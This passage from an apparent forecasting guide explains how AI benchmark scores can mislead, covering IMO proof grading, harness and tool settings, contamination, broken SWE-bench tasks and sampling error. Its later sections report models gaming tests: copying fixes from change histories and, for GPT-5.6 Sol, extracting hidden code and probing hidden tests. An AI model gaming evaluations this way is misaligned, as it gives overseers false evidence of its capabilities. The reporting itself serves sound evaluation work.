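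The clipped language bothered people. In the online discussion *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), one mathematician reported seeing others say they would take points off a student who wrote so confusingly. Davis and Marcus thought OpenAI should lose no points for style, since the IMO gives full marks to plenty of untidy student work.

None of these readers had the official scheme either. Lacking it was probably riskiest on Problem 3, where vEnhance sometimes had to call over the senior coordinator to assure team leaders that the marking really was that strict. Small mistakes caused the trouble there, such as a single wrong value in an example that otherwise worked. No reader reported a mistake of this kind in OpenAI's proof.

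### One point from silver

The gold cutoff in 2025 was 35 points, exactly the score OpenAI's markers gave its system, so losing a single point would have meant missing gold. Let p be the probability that a proof given 7 points by OpenAI's markers would also have got 7 from the coordinators. If the five proofs are independent, the probability that all of them would have got 7 from the coordinators is p⁵, which is 0.86 for p = 0.97 and 0.59 for p = 0.90.

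The table compares this with the expected total and the chance of reaching 34, assuming that a proof that doesn't keep its 7 drops to a 6.

| Chance that each 7 survives (p) | Expected total | Chance of at least 35 | Chance of at least 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 34.95 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 0.97 | 34.85 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 34.5 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

Doubts about marking hardly change the expected score. Even at p = 0.90, it drops by only half a point, which would not visibly change a trend line. But at that same p there is still a 41% chance that the system missed gold, which mattered a great deal to anyone who had bet on the medal result in a prediction market. If the cutoff had been one point lower, that chance would have been 8%.

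The independence assumption probably makes these figures slightly too pessimistic. If coordinators generally shared a view of OpenAI's style, good or bad, it would have affected the marking of all five proofs. For a given p, this correlation makes it more likely that all five survive. If the five results were perfectly correlated, the chance of gold would be p itself, 0.97 or 0.90.

Three markers agreed on every proof, and several capable readers then looked for errors and reported none. That suggests p is nearer 0.97 than 0.90, which gives odds of about six to one that official marking would have confirmed the gold. But the three markers' agreement is weaker evidence than three separate official opinions, because none of them had the marking scheme and they could all have failed to deduct the same marks.

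### How well markers agree

MathArena's first study of proofs showed why the choice of marker matters. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the USAMO 2025 problems to leading models within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried each problem four times. Two experienced human judges marked every solution independently, using marking schemes the researchers wrote because the official ones were not public. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the points and every other model got less than 5%. Two AI models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also marked the solutions and gave up to 20 times as many points as the human judges.

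Those models are long out of date, both as contestants and as markers. AI markers improved quickly during 2025, especially when researchers gave them a reference solution and a marking scheme. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested one such marker on 60 olympiad-style problems, divided into a basic and an advanced set. The average marks it gave a group of public models had a correlation with the averages human experts gave the same models of 0.96 on the basic set and 0.93 on the advanced set.

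A correlation that high means the AI marker ranks models in nearly the same order as people do. The marks themselves could still be wrong, because a marker that gave every model three points more than the humans did would still correlate perfectly with them. Individual proofs could also get the wrong mark, since errors on single proofs can cancel out in an average. In a separate test, the same researchers asked models to place 1,000 solutions in one of four grade bands without a reference solution or marking scheme. The best model agreed with the human experts on little more than half of them.

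Google DeepMind (2026) later reported a score of up to 90% for Gemini Deep Think on the advanced set. Before comparing that figure with another company's, a forecaster should find out whether people or the automatic marker awarded the points.

For a single exam, the average error per problem is more useful. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reports expert marks for 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Its best AI marker differed from the experts by an average of 0.93 points on the 0–7 scale. Six errors of that size would change an IMO total by 5.6 points if they all went the same way, and by much less if some marks were too generous and others too harsh.

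Human experts disagree too. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, where markers only had to say whether a proof was correct, a second human judge agreed with the first about 90% of the time, and the best AI model agreed with the human verdict about 85% of the time. By that measure, AI markers were already close to people in mid-2025. But the 90% figure comes from a sample with many flawed and borderline proofs, so it is too low a value of p for OpenAI's five proofs.

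In a small comparison at the 2026 IMO, NVIDIA's AI checks gave about two points more than the official graders did. The difference did not change the medal, but it would have lowered the medal of a system that the AI checks had put at 30, one point above the gold cutoff. Anthropic's AI markers agreed completely with its human experts on Claude Opus 5, but every proof the experts read was correct, so a marker that accepted everything would have agreed just as well.

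AI markers may also favour their own model's work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models scored their own summaries above other models' summaries that people considered equally good. The models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Judging summaries depends more on taste than judging proofs does, so the effect on olympiad marks may be smaller. But Claude-based agents reportedly marked the proofs behind Deedy Das's 2026 score for Claude Fable 5, so the finding is still a reason to discount that score until someone else has marked the same proofs.

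Some systems also use a model to check their work while they are still solving the problem. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang had models check and improve their own proofs before submitting them. In an early version, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five IMO problems as OpenAI's and Google's systems, although it received hints on two of them. This checking helps the system write better proofs, but it is part of the attempt, so the finished proofs still need a separate marker. Epoch AI noted at the time that nobody had independently verified Huang and Yang's proofs.

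### From marks to a human rank

Even when everyone accepts the marks, comparing them with people's results can go wrong. By Marcus's count, 26 of the 630 contestants in 2025 scored above 35 and 45 scored exactly 35. An AI system with 35 points therefore tied for 27th place, in the top 4.3%. Counted from the bottom of the tie, it was 71st, in the top 11.3%. With one point less, it would have been 72nd at best. Medals are also hard to compare across years because their cutoffs change. The gold cutoff was six points higher in 2025 than in 2024.

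The best-known dispute over an AI system's rank among human test takers concerned GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400 and put the model at about the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024) examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. A score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile in figures from the February sitting in Illinois, but many February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and they score well below the usual candidates.

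Martínez then compared the same 298 points with other groups:

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at a recent July sitting | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

These changes came from using different comparison groups, not from re-marking the exam. Depending on the group, GPT-4 was either ahead of nine in ten test takers or slightly behind the typical new lawyer.

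Martínez also checked GPT-4's marks. He reproduced the score on the multiple-choice half, where marking requires no judgment. He could not confirm the essay score in the same way because the markers had not followed the official procedure for marking candidates' essays.

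## How test conditions change a score

Two testers can give the same model the same questions, grade every answer accurately and still publish different scores because they ran the test differently. Some differences in test conditions barely affect the score, while others change it by 20 points or more. Epoch AI measured or collected the sizes of many of these effects in *Why benchmarking is hard*.

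### Model version, prompt and temperature

A developer may test a version of its model that it never releases. According to BusinessGhana, Meta admitted in April 2025 that it had promoted scores from a version different from the one it gave outside developers. Unreleased versions usually score higher, because a developer has a strong incentive to show its best one.

Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Higher effort usually raises the score, sometimes only slightly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath at medium effort and 27% at high effort. The effect was larger for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed the model's score in its announcement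 from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication, and that the higher figure came from an effort level customers cannot buy. Five figures in that announcement changed after publication, so forecasters should save a dated copy of any announcement they rely on.

Prompt and temperature matter much less for current models on simple tests. The four testing programs that Epoch AI compared use the same GPQA Diamond questions and answers, but word the instructions differently and have default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch AI varied both settings for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. But it saw a similar spread when it repeated the test without changing anything, and one run of 198 questions has a standard error of about √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or 3 percentage points. A forecaster therefore has no reason to adjust a score for these settings. Prompts can still have a large effect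 when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools.

### Tools and computing budget

Tools such as web search and a code interpreter usually raise a score. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions across many subjects, shows by how much. NVIDIA lists results with and without tools on its page for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
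|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.1% | 50.2% | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (text questions only) | 25.1% | 40.8% | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 43.2% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 |

Kimi K2.5 ranks fourth of the five models without tools and first with them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* says the company reran rival models only where no public score existed, so some of the rivals' gains from using tools may be calculated from tests run in different ways.

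A larger computing budget also tends to raise a score. When Epoch AI raised its FrontierMath limit from 100,000 to a million tokens per problem, GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so those problems cannot account for the whole rise. The rest may be chance, or GPT-5 may have worked differently because the prompt told it about the higher limit. Epoch AI adopted the new limit in November 2025 and reran only some recent models, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A trend line that crosses that date may therefore mix scores from two budgets.

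### Several attempts at each question

Some reports count a question as solved if any of several attempts was right. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds 25% of the time has a 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. Researchers call this measure pass@4, and the ordinary single-attempt score pass@1. The extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer among the four. A tester with an answer key can do that, but a user with a new problem often can't.

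Majority voting, in which the system tries a question several times and submits its most common answer, needs no answer key. It helps on questions the system usually gets right and can hurt on the others. If the system makes five independent attempts and an answer needs at least three votes, a 60% chance of success rises to 68%, but a 25% chance falls to 10%. When the wrong answers are all different, the right one can win with only two votes, so submitting the most common answer will usually do better on hard questions than requiring three votes.

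Averaging over repeated runs makes a score more stable without raising it. Moonshot AI, for example, published Kimi K2.5's mean score over 32 runs of the AIME.

The formula greatly overestimates what repeated attempts achieve on a real benchmark. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 FrontierMath problems. It also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once, next to the share the formula predicts from GPT-5's single-attempt score.

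| Attempts | GPT-5, measured | GPT-5, formula | ChatGPT Agent, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | over 99% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | over 99% | not run |

The formula fails because questions differ in difficulty, so a failed attempt is evidence that the next attempt at the same question will fail too. A system that always solves 25 questions out of 100 and never solves the other 75 will score 25% however often it tries. Four attempts would bring it to 68% only if it had the same 25% chance on every question. Real benchmarks are somewhere in between. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

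Using the formula backwards, to estimate a single-attempt score from a multiple-attempt score, is just as misleading. If a report gave only GPT-5's score of 39% after four attempts, the formula would give a single-attempt score of about 12%, but the measured score was 29%. A forecaster could safely conclude only that the single-attempt score was between about 12% and 39%.

### Harness, API provider and question subset

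Changing the harness can raise or lower a score substantially. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix, Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model. A harness designed around one model usually raises that model's score. Using the same simple harness for every model makes comparison easier but may hide what the best models can do.

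Outside testers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests. The choice of API can affect the score because some APIs do not support all of a model's features. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test that simulates customer service, differed by 23 points between its own API and a widely used standard one. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API.

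For models that anyone can host, the choice of provider can matter even more. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through the best providers and below 40% through the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, whose figures were read off Epoch AI's charts. Provider faults such as cut-off replies almost always lower a score. Amazon Bedrock never received the effort setting for gpt-oss, so all three effort levels performed the same.

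Published scores should vary less than that, because in this experiment Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, which it normally avoids. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and withholds results affected by persistent failures, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. When a tester reports the number of failures, a forecaster can estimate their effect. For example, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 38% on FrontierMath after marking 10 of 290 problems wrong because of API errors. Leaving those ten out gives about 39%.

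Leaving questions out can raise or lower a score, depending on how hard they are. Because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. A score of 70% on those 477 would mean between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the missing 23 the model would have solved.

On Humanity's Last Exam, questions with images are harder for Kimi K2.5 than questions with text alone. Moonshot AI reported that the model scored 31.5% on text questions and 21.3% on image questions without tools. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* uses only the 2,158 text questions. Excluding the image questions raises Kimi K2.5's score from 30.1% on the full set to 31.5%.

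### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI's Mark Chen said in a livestream that existing models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, while o3 could solve over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI published its own result on 18 April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. In Epoch's test, the released model scored about 10%.

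Much of the difference between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 probably came from the computing budget. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. If OpenAI got both of its scores from the same model and questions, the way it ran the test was enough to explain the whole gap.

The model had also changed by its public release, and the public o3 used less computing than the version the ARC Prize Foundation had tested earlier. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use, and that its benchmark results might differ as a result. The smaller computing budget was part of the change at release, so the change in the model and the change in computing overlap as explanations.

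The question set grew from 180 problems to 290, which explains at most part of the difference between o3's scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set kept all 180 and o3 answered the same 45 correctly, it would score 15.5% even if it failed every new problem.

OpenAI's harness may also have been better. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI had claimed over 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, when it prompted the model to use a Python tool, while the same model scored 11% in Epoch AI's harness. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests and could only list the harness, the amount of computing and the question set as possible causes, so forecasters cannot divide the 15 points precisely among them.

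OpenAI also commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It has the solutions to all but 50, for which it receives only the problem statements. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI explained only later who owned the problems and who could see the solutions.

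Even if OpenAI never trained on the solutions, access to them gave it an advantage over its rivals, because it could check which settings worked best. OpenAI's funding does not seem to have influenced Epoch AI's test of o3, since Epoch AI was free to publish its results and reported a score less than half of what OpenAI had claimed.

A forecaster who expected the public o3 to score 25% was badly wrong in April. But GPT-5 had scored 25% to 27% in Epoch AI's standard harness by October 2025, so the December claim of 25% was a reasonable guide to what a public model would score within a year.

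### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. It therefore does much better if it can build on what it has already worked out.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting its start. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

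When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the Semi-Private games:

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
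|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different harnesses and different effort settings. When effort is held constant, the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at max effort and 80 at low effort. At max effort, it also cost less to run, at $17,332 against $26,098.

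OpenAI put the 99.9% score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and argues that tests should use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It considers the Standard harness the fair comparison between companies, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with that harness. It also said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

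The 99.9% is better evidence of what someone can build with Astra, because any developer can use the same API features. The 62.7% should be compared with other models' Standard scores. TNW acknowledged that many reports, including some of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, a gain of 55 points. With reasoning kept, Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's test, which suggests a gain of about 60 points, though Sol played the public games in that test. Astra's improvement is therefore very large with either harness, provided both models use the same one.

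### An alleged 20-point discrepancy

Sometimes a developer's score and an outside tester's appear to conflict only because the test conditions differed. MindStudio, a company that sells access to AI models, claims in its blog post *What Is Benchmark Gaming in AI?* that Moonshot AI reported 50% for "Kimi K2" on Humanity's Last Exam and that independent researchers found 29.4%. The post presents the gap as a well-documented example of inflated scores.

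Moonshot has released several models with K2 in their names. The Decoder reported that Moonshot claimed 44.9% with tools for Kimi K2 Thinking. The 50% figure matches Kimi K2.5's score of 50.2% with search, code and web browsing. Moonshot's score for K2.5 without tools was 30.1%, less than a point above the supposedly independent figure.

The source of the 29.4% is less clear, because MindStudio doesn't say who ran the test. Artificial Analysis is a plausible candidate. Its article *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports testing the model with reasoning switched on, but gives no score for Humanity's Last Exam. The 29.4% is unlikely to be Artificial Analysis' result for the older Kimi K2 Thinking, which Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* reports as 22.3% without tools.

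If the 29.4% is a text-only score without tools, the matching Moonshot figure is 31.5% and the gap is 2.1 points. With 2,158 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so chance could explain most of that gap. Most likely, the 29.4% and the figure it conflicts with both describe Kimi K2.5, the first without tools and the second with them. MindStudio lists tool use among the possible causes of the discrepancy. Until someone identifies the tester, a forecaster should not count this case as evidence that Moonshot inflates its scores.

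### What a report has to state

Before comparing a score with another one, a forecaster needs to know:

- the exact model version and its effort setting
- which questions the tester used, and how many it left out
- which tools the model had, including web search
- the harness, with its version and prompt
- the limit on tokens or time for each question
- the number of attempts, and how the tester turned them into one score
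- the API provider, and how the tester counted failed requests.

If a report omits one of these test conditions, the usual remedy is to widen the uncertainty and leave the score alone. Suppose a report gives a model 60% on SWE-bench Verified without naming the harness. Chance alone gives a standard error of 2.2 points on 500 problems. Epoch AI found ranges of 11 and 15 points across three harnesses, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 8 points between harnesses. Combining the two gives √(2.2² + 8²), or about 8.3 points. The estimate stays at 60% because the unnamed harness could have been better or worse than the one the forecaster has in mind.

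Correcting a score for test conditions makes sense only where someone has measured their effect, preferably on the same model. For Kimi K2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a forecaster can subtract 20.1 points to remove the benefit of tools. For a new model that scored 50% with tools, the best available guide is the average gain of the five models in the earlier table, 13.5 points, which gives an estimate of 36.5% without tools. The five gains have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so the uncertainty in that estimate is plus or minus about 5 points.

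If the report doesn't say whether the new model had tools, and both possibilities seem equally likely, its score without tools is either 50% or about 36.5%. The average is 43%, with a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. Asking the developer whether the model had tools would narrow that range more than any further calculation.

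## Leaked questions, chance and selective publication

A developer can disclose every test condition, report the score accurately and still mislead readers. The model may have seen the questions in training. The tasks may be faulty, or the model may have found a way to pass them without solving them. The score may be high by chance, or the developer may have tested several versions and published the best result.

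### How questions reach training data

Most contamination requires no bad intent. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where people post exam problems and their solutions.

A developer can also fit a model to an exam's questions without training it on them, by using its scores on the exam to tune settings or choose between versions of the model (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *MathArena*). Testing can leak questions too, even from an unpublished benchmark. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point out that anyone who tests a commercial model through an API has to send the questions to the company that runs it. The company can log them, and they may end up in the training data of a later model.

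The effect can be large. Truong and colleagues cite an early test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

A new exam protects against this for a short time. MathArena tests models between a few hours and a few days after a contest, and developers need much longer than that to train a model on new problems. But this protection only covers models that already exist when the contest takes place. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the same project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on each of two February 2026 contests, AIME and HMMT, the second of which is run by Harvard and MIT students. GPT-5.5 came out in April, so the contest dates don't rule out contamination, though it may not have affected the scores.

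New exams can also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and found eight in a similar form, compared with one from that year's HMMT. Most of these were easy, and they concluded that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

### What fresh questions reveal

To measure contamination, researchers compare a model's score on an old exam with its score on a new one of the same kind, but they have to allow for differences in difficulty. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) broke down scores on AIME exams from 1983 to 2025 and found that most models did much worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams than on others. A drop in score from 2024 to 2025 could therefore be due entirely to the 2025 exam being harder.

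Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants' scores to correct for this. A model's 2024 and 2025 scores should fall at about the same percentile of students in each year. On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, probably because it is less well known and its problems are less likely to be in the training data.

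*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar comparison for small open models. The table gives average scores over ten runs for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and two models that other teams made by training it further. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own scores show how much harder the new exam was.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting point) | 20.7% | 8.7% |
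| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% |

The extra training added 10 and 7 points on the old exam, AIME 2024, and essentially nothing on the new one. The researchers call this overfitting. The result doesn't prove that the 2024 questions were in the training data, because the teams might have chosen their methods by how well they worked on that exam.

These measurements are from 2025, and the exams have since become too easy for the leading models. A model that would score 97% without having seen the questions can gain at most 3 points from seeing them. Contamination now matters more on harder benchmarks, where scores have more room to rise. MathArena has therefore added questions taken from recent research papers, with new ones every month. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on these, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. MathArena does not allow web search on these questions, because a model could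 find the paper that contains the answer.

The other solution is to keep questions private. Outsiders then can't check the questions for mistakes and have to trust the owner, which may sell services to the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues recommend a compromise modelled on the SAT, the US college admission test. The SAT's owner keeps current questions secret but publishes what the test measures and how well it predicts university grades. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also uses private questions, and the next section covers its results.

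Contamination almost always raises a score, whereas an unnamed harness can shift it either way. If a forecaster has only a score on an old public exam, the range around it should therefore extend further below the score than above it.

### Faulty tasks in two coding benchmarks

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests. The project's programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests sometimes reject other correct fixes.

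OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the task description. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the other 7 had other problems.

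Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that wrote a correct repair for every task but was marked wrong on all the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. A forecaster who attributed that slowdown to the models' limits would have been at least partly mistaken. The share of flawed tasks among the other 362 is probably much lower than 59.4%, since o3 regularly solved them.

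Contamination raised scores on the same benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify, but the model's reasoning included the memorized detail that the parameter was added around version 4.1. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks using memorized details like this, contamination added 6.2 points to its score.

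OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced some of the original repairs or task descriptions. For one task, Gemini reproduced the repair, including the line numbers, when given only the identification number. This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but the audit does not estimate how many points each one gained from it.

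OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. By July it had withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found that 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

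*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which found that between 15% and 24% of tasks were unsolvable. This result is closer to OpenAI's than it looks, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests accepted incomplete repairs. Without these tasks, the share in OpenAI's AI-assisted review falls from 27.4% to about 23%.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, although only roughly 70% of the tasks were sound. They must have passed some of the broken tasks through lenient tests, good guesses or knowledge of the original repair. Above about 70%, a higher score may reflect how well a model copes with the benchmark's faults more than how well it programs.

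### Passing a test without solving it

A model can also find the answer during the test. IQuest-Coder, an open model with 40 billion parameters, attracted attention by beating much larger models on SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, a developer known as Xeophon then discovered that the test environment included the project's complete change history, and the model had read the human programmers' later fixes there.

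IQuest-Coder's makers first claimed 81.4%, then reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, according to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*. The difference is 26 tasks out of 500. Outside testers can prevent this kind of copying. Epoch AI, for example, deletes all of the code's history after the date of the bug report and blocks internet access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

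SWE-bench Pro had the same weakness. Artificial Analysis dropped it from its rankings after finding that some models copied fixes from the change history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A study by Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it passed, according to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when it had no access to the history or most of the internet.

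Looked-up repairs accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, but closing off the sources lowered the score by only 14. The model could evidently write most of those repairs itself. A forecaster should therefore not subtract every case of copying from a score. A second run with the loophole closed gives a much better estimate of what the model can do unaided.

METR, which tests AI systems, faced a harder version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, meaning how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

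The result depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. METR considers none of the three robust. The first is probably too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The last gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

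METR used other evidence, including OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. To compare Sol with earlier models, a forecaster should use the 11.3-hour figure, since METR applies the rule behind it to all of them, and should keep the wide interval. Even then, the rule lowers Sol's score more than that of a model that rarely cheats. Claude Mythos Preview had scored at least 16 hours, but that doesn't show it was more capable than Sol.

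### Chance in a short exam

A score from sound, unseen questions still depends on luck. Suppose a model has a true success rate p, meaning the share it would get right of an endless supply of similar questions. On a single question it scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that result is p(1 − p). If the n questions in an exam are independent, their variances add up to np(1 − p). The score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². That leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is its square root:

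√(p(1 − p)/n)

The table shows what this means for a model with a true rate of 80%.

| Exam | Questions | Standard error | Range for about 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AIME paper | 15 | 10.3 points | 60% to 100% |
| Both AIME papers of a year | 30 | 7.3 points | 66% to 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.8 points | 74% to 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.8 points | 76% to 84% |

A tester needs four times as many questions to halve the standard error. On 30 questions, a score of 87% instead of 80% means two more correct answers, which could easily be luck. Chance affects a comparison between two models less if both answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

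### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the variation in how a model answers the same questions. It doesn't reduce the role of luck in which questions the benchmark includes, and it doesn't correct for contamination or faulty tasks.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small open models 20 times each on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and found that a model's score could vary by as much as 15 points from run to run. Their text gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but most of those in their main results, which use ten runs per model, are between 2 and 9. The larger figures may instead be the gaps between the best and worst runs. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on an exam this short.

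One of their models, the smallest of DeepSeek's R1-Distill series, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024. At that rate, the formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points for one run. The model's scores on this fixed set of questions had a standard deviation of only 4.8 points, so the rest of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Because variances add, that part is √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.8 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the total standard error from 8.3 to 6.9 points, and no number of runs would bring it below 6.8.

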